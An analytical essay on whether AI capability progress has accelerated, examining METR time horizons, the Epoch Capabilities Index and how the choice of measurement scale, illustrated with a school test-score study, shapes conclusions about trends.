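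Ge and colleagues dated the inflection for base models to 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning to 6 June 2026. Their model had a mean squared error of 204, and its forecast stayed close to METR's until early July 2026, when it began to flatten. At seven months per doubling, GPT-5's original 137 minutes would have grown to nearly seven hours by then. Since reasoning would have been halfway to its ceiling, the final horizon could be only about twice as long, or about 13 hours (21 with the adjustment for the newer tasks), unless base models still had room to improve. A work week is about twice the higher figure, so this forecast has also failed, at least without the further breakthrough they allowed for. The idea that successive technologies add up to an apparent exponential may still be right.

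### Converting human time into difficulty

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian accepted METR's data in October 2026 and questioned the unit. METR's curve assumes that the difficulty of a task for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f that may bend but never falls:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t).

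Each AI has its own ability α, and all of them share the function f, which converts the time a task takes a person into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted this model to the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. The fitted f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

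An AI's 50% horizon is the task length t at which βf(log₂ t) equals the AI's ability, α. The steeper f is, the more ability a model must gain to double its horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time outside the flat stretch and by 0.2 units within it, and that AI ability improves by one unit every six months.

| Rise in horizon | Doublings | Rise in difficulty | Time needed |
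|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 3.3 | 0.7 units | 4 months |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 units | 20 months |

The rises from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 to 300 minutes are both tenfold, so they look equally large on METR's chart, but the second requires five times as much progress. Steady improvement in ability would therefore appear on the chart as rapid growth followed by a sharp slowdown. Plotted in minutes, the same improvement would appear to speed up, because the second rise would take five times as long but add ten times as many minutes (270 rather than 27).

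A more flexible curve always fits the data used to make it at least as well as a less flexible one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks that were not used to fit it. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and used it to predict results on the fifth. On all 12 measures of accuracy, their model and a more elaborate version of it predicted better than a METR-style curve with one slope for all AIs.

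Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. The new curves substantially changed the horizons of six of these AIs, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves were almost the same. The evidence for the flat stretch comes from pooling the results, because the differences for most individual AIs were too uncertain to establish.

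The flat stretch does not overturn METR's trend. Neither method uses release dates to estimate horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the observed exponential growth. They compared the abilities from their more elaborate model with METR's log horizons. After a change of unit and zero point, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's log horizons matched these abilities more closely than their model's own horizons did.

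This is because an AI's results on every task affect its estimated ability, while the flat stretch affects only part of the range. METR assumes a straight line, which smooths over that stretch. Its figures are therefore less reliable as task lengths for some GPT-4-era models, but they still give almost exactly the same ranking and spacing of models as the fitted abilities. Exponential growth in METR's horizons corresponds to roughly steady growth in ability on this scale.

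That agreement may not extend to longer tasks. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. Horizons could grow quickly with little improvement in ability if f has another flat stretch between one day and one month, or stall while models continue to improve if f becomes steeper. A new suite with week-long tasks needs its own check of how human time relates to difficulty.

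### Horizons and the share of tasks solved

Gregory Lewis reached a similar result in August 2026 with much simpler arithmetic. Lewis plotted METR's log horizons against the raw share of tasks each model solved and found a nearly straight line, with a slight bend at about 25%. Each additional 6 percentage points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. Steady gains in the share of tasks solved therefore appear as exponential growth in minutes.

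The spread of task lengths accounts for the straight line. If a suite had the same number of tasks in each doubling of length from one second to 36 hours, each of the 17 doublings would contain about 6% of the tasks. When a model's success curve moved one doubling to the right without changing shape, the model would solve about 6% more of the suite. The relation breaks down near the top, where the suite runs out of longer tasks. It also depends on METR's choice of tasks. If most tasks took between one and two hours, accuracy would jump as models' horizons passed through that range, even if the horizons kept doubling at the same rate.

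Lewis then asked what would follow if minutes measured ability directly. The horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later.

| Scale | From GPT-3 to Opus 4.5 | From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 293 | 426 |
| Doublings | 10.9 | 1.3 |

One version update was a bigger advance, measured in minutes, than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, but measured in doublings it was about an eighth of the progress since GPT-3. Lewis considered the first conclusion absurd and took it as a reason not to treat minutes as an interval scale of ability. Changing the unit or the zero point would not change that conclusion.

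The example is extreme. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, its uncertainty interval was very wide, and on 80% horizons the update was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But each time a quantity doubles, it adds as much as it had accumulated before, so with a less exceptional model the same problem would arise just a few months later.

Lewis also suggested that the exponential comes from human working time, which may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to the person's ability. Someone who knows the multiplication tables can answer a multiplication question in a second but could need weeks for a hard university problem, and a child who doesn't know the tables has to work the same question out. Research on human response times supports this, since the logarithms of the times tend to follow a bell curve and the times themselves do not. If the explanation is right, steady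 progress in AI would produce exponential growth in horizons. But METR's results fit just as well if ability itself is growing exponentially and human time measures it directly, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### The case for human time

Human time has the advantage over accuracy and log-odds of meaning something outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian call this anchoring to an external scale the key idea of METR's chart, and Cotra calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. An eight-hour task takes twice as much labour as a four-hour one whatever AI can do, and employers pay for labour by the hour. Minutes are a reasonable unit for measuring how much human work a single request to an agent can replace, and growth in minutes has accelerated. Lewis accepted that this economic reading was more plausible than one in terms of intelligence.

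The length of a task depends on who does it, however. The professionals METR hires are new to each problem, and METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast on tasks drawn from METR's code. This difference matters less on a log scale. If everyone METR timed had been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, and the trend line would move down but keep the same slope.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

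Errors in measured task length that grow with the length of the task would change the slope. If METR had assigned its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had. If a true thousandfold range of task lengths appeared as a 500-fold range, a measured doubling time of seven months would correspond to a true one of 6.3 months.

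Human time also predicts difficulty better for some kinds of work than for others. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and another group's similar result for a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR also warns that its tasks, unlike most real jobs, come with complete instructions and produce results that a computer can score.

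*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio of 33 would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at the latest pace, without changing the shape of the trend. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, progress on real work has a longer doubling time, and dividing METR's figures by a constant can't correct for the difference. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, and the comparison uses horizons inferred from other benchmarks, not METR's own measurements.

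Some of the work in METR's November update has no comparable scale. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" on this work and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These grades rank the models without measuring the distance between them, so they show improvement but not whether it is slowing down or speeding up.

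## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the 2024 acceleration

METR's trend comes from one suite of software tasks. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single ability score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best scores on this index have risen about twice as fast since 2024 as before. Epoch AI regards this as a real acceleration. Gregory Lewis has suggested that the tests changed, and that steady progress measured with more sensitive tests could produce the same speedup in scores.

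### How the index joins tests

A single benchmark cannot show a long trend because it separates models only within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues that introduced the method, gives examples below and above that range. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on the mathematics test FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both answer almost every question correctly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

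Scores near the top of a benchmark also measure ability imprecisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so measuring a longer trend requires several benchmarks and a way to convert between their scores.

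The conversion uses item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together. Ho and colleagues did not have answers to individual questions for many benchmarks, so they treated each benchmark as one large question with a score between 0 and 1. The expected score is

σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how steeply the score rises with ability. The link function σ is S-shaped, and its inverse converts a score into log-odds, which equal α(C − D).

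If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark, because ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. A model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. If α is 2, the same scores put them only 1.5 units apart. Converting a gap in scores into a gap in ability therefore requires knowing α, the steepness of the test.

Models that took more than one test supply that information. Suppose that two models score 88% and 95% on an old test with an α of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Their abilities are then about 2 and 3. On a new test, they score 18% and 50%. A score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, so the new test has a difficulty of 3. The log-odds of the score rise by 1.5 for one unit of ability, so the new test's α is 1.5. A later model that scores 82% on the new test has an ability of 4, even if nobody ran it on the old one.

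A unit of ability changes the log-odds more on some benchmarks than on others, because α varies between them. If α were the same for every benchmark, a unit would always change the log-odds by the same amount, as in the Elo system.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The unit and zero point are arbitrary, and changing them cannot create or remove a bend in the trend. Epoch AI now sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

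The method assumes that one number describes a model's ability reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* supports this, reporting a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks. However, Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

The index is also closely related to METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that estimated ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the ECI was launched. A steady gain of 15 points a year would therefore mean about three doublings a year, or an eightfold increase in the horizon measured in minutes.

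### Simulated accelerations and false alarms

Before looking for an acceleration in real results, Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated ones. They simulated models whose ability improved at a constant rate and then suddenly two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, estimated abilities from these scores, and fitted two joined straight lines to the abilities of the best models over time. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold.

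With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half its baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

In simulations where the pace never changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. Their simulated benchmarks became harder over time, but the paper describes no trend in discrimination, so these rates do not cover the problem that Lewis raised later.

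In the real data, the best-fitting break was in April 2024. Ability grew by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the paper's threshold of two.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the analysis on the index itself, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The trend depends on only 17 of them, the ones that had set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates, and 8 April 2024 fit best, with the pace rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one was 1.3 to 3.1.

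The bent line scored better than a single straight line on two standard statistics that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in 90% of cases on one statistic and about 80% on the other. But the slope before the break depends partly on old, poorly measured models. GPT-3.5's score of 118.6, for example, had an interval from 104 to 122. Epoch AI also did not compare the bent line with a smoothly accelerating curve.

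### Four measures and eight curves

A fuller study followed in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability:

- the ECI, with a score for GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022;
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME competition and results from the MathArena site;
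- an index based on WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

The last two apply item response theory to individual questions, giving each question its own difficulty and discrimination. For WeirdML, Epoch AI first corrected the scores for guessing and for questions on which full marks were unattainable.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure y over time t:

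| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A possible jump and a new constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined lines | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by equal amounts |
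| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speed-up that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by equal proportions |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at a finite date |

Because METR's horizons were already in logarithms, an acceleration on that measure means that the doubling time became shorter.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results, to avoid rewarding them just for being flexible. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the curve's errors on later observations, then added one observation to the fit and repeated the process. It chose in advance to use errors over the following six months as the main test. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024.

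Epoch AI also prepared each series in four ways, because frequent releases can make progress look faster. In one version, it drew straight lines between successive record scores and gave every day equal weight. The main conclusions held in all four. To see which curves fit about equally well, Epoch AI removed observations and checked whether the ranking changed.

The ECI, the METR horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate. Cross-validation also does not remove all hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning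 models had arrived when it chose to fit them separately.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggested this might be because the test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in their recent training. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

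The three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check many of the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### When the speed-up began

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the break Epoch AI found in the index. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out a similar mismatch in METR's data, where the faster trend starts in February or March 2024 and includes several models without long reasoning.

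The break could appear early because the method requires the two fitted lines to join. Such a method cannot show a jump, so it can turn a jump in September 2024 into a bend that spring. In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024.

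The scores in the same analysis also suggest that models without long reasoning had sped up, however. The table gives the pace between selected record-setting models:

| Period | Models and scores | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) to GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) | 1.3 |
| April 2024 to February 2025, without long reasoning | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) to GPT-4.5 (137.6) | 11.3 |
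| September 2024 to August 2025, reasoning | o1-mini (136.6) to GPT-5 (150.0) | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to June 2026, reasoning | GPT-5 (150.0) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 14.9 |

The average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. The flat year reflects what Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls GPT-4's record run at the top of the index. The gain in that year is uncertain because GPT-4's score has an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were four points lower, the gain would be 5 points instead of 1.3. From April 2024 onwards, reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast as the others.

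This makes it harder to credit the whole acceleration to reasoning. Epoch AI describes the split as imperfect because several changes came within a few months. Developers used more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them, and models began to write out their reasoning.

The pace has hardly changed since then. The figures of 14.8 and 14.9 show no further speed-up during the first 21 months of reasoning models, which is evidence against the curves that keep getting steeper.

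### How sharper tests could bend the line

Lewis's explanation starts from the slopes that the index assigns to its benchmarks. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Benchmark developers also design their tests for current models and those expected soon, so the tests and the models change together.

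To see how a steeper test can create a bend, suppose ability rises by exactly one unit a year. The old test has a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The new one has a difficulty of 3 and an α of 1.5. An analyst uses the old test up to year 3, then switches to the new one but wrongly assumes its α is also 1.

| Year | True ability | Old test | New test | Analyst's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% | 0 |
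| 1 | 1 | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 18% | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 82% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 95% | 6 |

The estimate speeds up by half in year 3, although nothing happened to the models.

The ECI avoids this mistake because it estimates a separate α for every benchmark. The models from years 2 and 3 have scores on both tests. They differ by 1 in log-odds on the old test and 1.5 on the new one, so the fit would assign the new test an α of 1.5 and place the last two models at 4 and 5. A higher α on newer benchmarks is therefore not by itself evidence of distortion, since it may show that the index has made the right correction.

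The correction works only if the step from 88% to 95% on the old test is one unit, and that figure comes from the link function. The index assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and steepness. If the last questions on the old test are instead unusually easy for a model at that level, the step could be only two-thirds of a unit. The new test's α would then be 2.25, and each later step would also be two-thirds of a unit. Progress would have slowed in year 2, but the index would still show a steady pace because the scores would be the same.

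The distortion can also go the other way, so that the index hides a real acceleration. If faulty answer keys limited the old test to 97%, the step from 88% to 95% would be about 1.6 units when the odds are calculated against that ceiling. The new test's α would be slightly below 1, and the later steps would also be about 1.6 units. Lewis's explanation therefore requires both a difference in discrimination and assumed curves that are wrong in a direction that makes recent gains look too large.

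Lewis finds it implausible that curves of the same shape fit tests as varied as chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks. The available data are too noisy to identify the right shape. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, the line predicted held-out scores about as well. A rise from 88% to 95% equals a rise from 27% to 49% on the S-curve, but is only about a third as large on the straight line.

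Replacing one common curve with another would probably not change the broad trend, and Lewis agrees. Letting each benchmark have any rising curve is a more serious change, because the scores would then determine only the order of the models.

The fitting method may distort the index, because it uses a penalty that pulls the estimated discrimination slopes towards zero. When Lewis removed the penalty, the ratio of newer benchmarks' slopes to older ones' rose from about 1.5 to about 2. If the larger ratio is right, the penalised fit understates the relative slopes of newer benchmarks by a quarter, and could exaggerate recent gains in ability by a third relative to earlier ones. That would account for part of the bend on the ECI, and the measured speed-up would shrink from 1.85 times to about 1.4, which is still inside Epoch AI's interval.

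### A change in what the tests measure

Lewis also argues that the mix of abilities the index measures has shifted towards reasoning. A single slope for each benchmark cannot fully correct for this.

Suppose models have two abilities, reasoning and everything else, and both improve by one unit a year. Old and new tests then show the same pace, however they weight the two. Now suppose reasoning speeds up to two units a year while the rest stays at one. An old test that gives reasoning a quarter of the weight would show a pace of 1.25, and a new test that gives it three-quarters would show 1.75. If the old tests are saturated by then, only the larger figure enters the index.

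The acceleration in this example is real, but the index exaggerates how general it is. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about mathematics and programming. Lewis accepts that the rotation may be appropriate, since reasoning could matter more for the most important abilities as models improve.

The robustness checks by Ho and colleagues do not test for this. When they removed benchmarks at random, the overall rate of progress changed little, with a median of 0.54 units a year against 0.55 with all the benchmarks included. But random removal leaves the balance between old and new tests roughly as it was. They also compared benchmarks that developers publicise with benchmarks that developers do not, and found no statistically significant difference (0.12 units). All the benchmarks in that comparison came from 2024 or later.

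Lewis sees some support for the explanation in Epoch AI's other measures. Progress on WeirdML, a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination, did not accelerate. The mathematics index, which combines the pre-2024 MATH Level 5 with later tests of higher discrimination, appeared to bend less than the ECI. This evidence is weak, as Lewis partly acknowledges. Epoch AI's account also predicts no acceleration on WeirdML, and the mathematics index estimates each question's discrimination, which should absorb much of the difference.

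### The join in METR's tasks

METR's horizons also accelerated in 2024, but Lewis doubts that this is independent confirmation, because METR's suite has a similar join. About a quarter of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are the longer tasks in HCAST. The share of tasks that the best models solved began to rise faster at about the time they had mastered the short tasks.

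The longer tasks may distinguish more sharply between stronger and weaker models because they require many steps, so small gains in accuracy per step compound. Steady progress would then appear as slow gains on the short tasks and faster gains on the long ones.

METR's method is less able to correct for this than the ECI. It fits a separate slope for each model but not for each set of tasks, so each model's curve has to cover every set. Lewis found that changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on all the short tasks it had failed oddly lowered its time horizon by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

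This shows that the short tasks can distort an individual horizon, but not that they caused the acceleration. Lewis also notes that METR's original paper found a steeper trend when it used HCAST alone, which fits the idea that HCAST tasks discriminate more sharply. Comparing the early and late parts of the HCAST trend would be more useful. If that trend also steepens in 2024, combining HCAST with the short tasks cannot be the cause of the acceleration.

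### Epoch AI's later results

Epoch AI says the scale is linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. This explanation states the assumption that Lewis disputes but does not answer the objection about test curves.

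The September analysis, published after Lewis's argument, used the same index and again separated reasoning models from other models. It did not test whether changes in discrimination could explain the result. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a move to a Bayesian version of the index, which estimates a range of plausible values for each ability. The stated aims were better uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

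Later scores have stayed close to the reasoning trend. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model it listed up to mid-August scored higher. By then the trend line had reached 164.5, but the record was still within the 90% interval for the next leading model. The line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027. By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, though neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Epoch AI tried them on its own work.

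A continuing straight line fits both explanations equally well. Progress may have settled into a faster pace with reasoning models, or the index may have switched once to sharper tests and kept using them.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct evidence would come from tests that cover both sides of the break, hard enough that models from 2025 still made many mistakes but easy enough that models from 2023 scored well above chance. If log-odds on one such test began rising faster in 2024, the cause could not be a join between benchmarks. The shape of that test's own curve could still be the cause, so several tests with different formats would be more convincing than one.

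A reader suggested that Epoch AI recalculate the index either by estimating each model's ability using only benchmarks older than the model, or by allowing a benchmark's discrimination to differ between models released before and after it. Lewis expected the acceleration to remain after a change of common link function, and to become only slightly smaller with older benchmarks. Lewis would not treat either result as proof that the acceleration was real, but thought its disappearance would be strong evidence that it was not. If Lewis is right about older benchmarks, new tests explain only a small part of the acceleration.

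Researchers could use simulations to estimate the size of the effect. They could repeat the false-alarm test by Ho and colleagues, keeping the rise in ability steady but making the newer benchmarks 1.5 or 2 times as steep, with slightly different curves. If realistic differences often produced a bend as large as the one in the index, that would considerably strengthen Lewis's explanation. If only curves unlike any seen in the data produced such a bend, the acceleration would be much harder to dismiss.

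Separate scales for different abilities could show how widely progress sped up. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four scales, including agentic capabilities and fluid intelligence. Estimates on separate scales are less stable than a single score, and four of the paper's ten runs settled on a different solution that moved some forecasts by months or years. But if progress also sped up on the scales furthest from mathematics and coding, measured with tests from both periods, a shift towards reasoning tests would not easily explain it.

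## What can decide between two scales

The acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on a curve that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark. The other cases also depend on a choice of scale, which people defended in different ways.

| Case | Preferred scale | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Log error | Accuracy cannot exceed 100% |
| Computer chess | Elo | Chess officials already used it |
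| MMLU | Odds | A score of 85% cannot double |
| GPQA Diamond | Accuracy | If a score means something, so does its maximum |
| Accuracy per step | Length of task | Longer tasks are worth more |
| METR | Human working time | Minutes mean something outside the test |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Estimated ability | One type of curve links ability to scores on every test |

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which is a reason to distrust it near the top of a test, but this does not determine which scale should replace it. Log error, log-odds and the reciprocal of the error rate are all unbounded as accuracy approaches 100%, and they often lead to different conclusions about the pace of progress.

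### Why a straight line is not evidence for a scale

An analyst can straighten any series that keeps rising by changing its scale. Let p(t) be the record accuracy at time t, and let g(p) be the date on which a system first reached accuracy p. Then g(p(t)) = t, a straight line. On this scale the ImageNet winner of 2012 scores 2012 and the winner of 2015 scores 2015, so progress is steady no matter how quickly or slowly accuracy rose.

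A scale that gives no number to a score nobody has reached cannot be used to forecast. A scale defined by a formula can, but formulas that agree on past scores may give different forecasts. Yearly scores of 50, 75 and 87.5% form a straight line in log error, which gives a forecast of 93.75% for the next year. Another scale could match log error up to 87.5% and then give every further percentage point the value a point has at 87.5%. The past scores would still form a straight line, but the forecast would be 96.2% for the next year and above 100% for the year after.

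### Trends that survive every rescaling

A claim is safer if it holds on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, the economists Bond and Lang (2013) looked for such claims in American reading tests. Earlier research had found that black children started school modestly behind white children and fell much further behind by third grade (about age nine). Bond and Lang asked how much of that widening depended on the scoring.

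Their toy example is a test of three skills that children learn in order, with scores a, b, c and d for mastering none, one, two or all three. Two black children score a and c, and two white children score b and c. A year later, every child has learned one more skill, so the black children score b and d and the white children c and d. If each skill counts as one point, the gap between the averages is half a point in both years, or 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread). If only the second skill matters, the gap grows from 0 to 1.15 standard deviations, and if the second skill hardly matters, it falls from 1.15 to 0.

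Bond and Lang then searched for the rescalings of real scores that made the gap grow most and least. Where a test had few possible scores, they could adjust every step separately. For nearly continuous scores, they used sixth-degree polynomials and rejected any that changed the order of the scores. They also looked for the scale on which an earlier test best predicted a later one. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations for two surveys, one of the children of women in a long-running study (CNLSY) and one of children who entered kindergarten in 1998 (ECLS-K).

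| Scale | CNLSY, kindergarten | CNLSY, third grade | ECLS-K, kindergarten | ECLS-K, third grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Best prediction | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

In the first survey, even the direction of the trend depends on the scale. In the second, the growth ranges from 0.05 to 0.64. The third-grade gap depends less on the scale, and is at least half a standard deviation on all four scales in the second survey.

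The extreme scales group scores into tiers, with nearly equal scores inside each tier and large jumps between tiers. Bond and Lang did not dismiss these scales, because young children may differ mainly in a few abilities, such as recognising letters or words. The published scale also produced some growth in the gap by itself. When Bond and Lang kept the children's ranks fixed and changed only the spacing of scores from grade to grade, the gap in the second survey still grew by 0.09 to 0.13.

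### The same test for AI scores

On a single AI benchmark, each new record is higher than all the earlier ones, so a rescaling can stretch or shrink the latest gain without changing the others. Because rescaling can give the gains any positive sizes, no claim that the record is speeding up or slowing down holds on every scale. Similarly, the bounds for schoolchildren were wide because about 95% of the children entering kindergarten in the second survey scored below the lowest third-grade score.

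Comparisons over the same range of scores do not depend on the scale. If one developer's models climb from 40% to 70% in a year and another's from 50% to 65%, the first developer gained more on every scale, because its range contains the other's. The ratio of two speeds at the same score does not depend on the scale either. If g converts accuracy to a new scale, two series that pass through accuracy p at speeds u and v have speeds g'(p)u and g'(p)v on that scale, and g'(p) cancels out of the ratio. An analyst can therefore say that open models crossed 60% twice as fast as closed models had, without choosing a scale.

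Changing the scale also doesn't affect time lags or costs at a fixed score. The cost of training a network to 93% on ImageNet fell nearly 200-fold, whichever scale one uses for accuracy. But these comparisons measure how quickly followers catch up or old results become cheaper, so they don't show whether the best systems are improving faster.

Researchers could copy the school study more directly by comparing groups of models. For each year, they would divide the gap between the average scores of open and closed models by the standard deviation of all the scores, then search for the rescalings that make the result grow most and least over time. Even which group is ahead depends on the scale, unless one group has at least as large a share of its models above every possible cutoff.

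For a single record, the calculation used above for GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU is more useful. Dividing the earlier pace in percentage points by the later pace gives a break-even weight, which is how many times as much as an earlier point an average later point must count for progress to have been steady. The next table compares this weight with the weights that three common scales give to later points, using scores from the cases above and assuming a ceiling of 100%.

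| Periods compared | Break-even weight | Log-odds | Log error | Reciprocal of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2011–2013 and 2013–2015 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, 2024–2025 and 2025–2026 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| MMLU, GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to o3 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| MMLU, GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 5.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet contest, 2012–2015 and 2015–2017 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 7.3 |

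A slowdown becomes a speed-up on any scale whose weight is above the break-even weight. Log-odds and log error give weights above it for CIFAR-10 but well below it in the other four rows. Wrong answer keys would raise the weights in the last three columns but not the break-even weight, so people who disagree about the ceiling can still agree on how large a correction the claim needs. They would then have to argue about whether a late point is worth five or six early ones, which requires a reason to prefer some scales to others.

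### Convention and natural units

Felten preferred Elo because chess players had adopted it before anyone argued about AI. One advantage of an established scale is that nobody chose it to produce the trend in dispute. But wide use doesn't prove that a scale's steps are equal. The makers of IQ tests, for example, convert ranks into a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition. Bond and Lang saw no strong reason to expect ability to follow a bell curve, and pointed out that earnings and wealth are heavily skewed.

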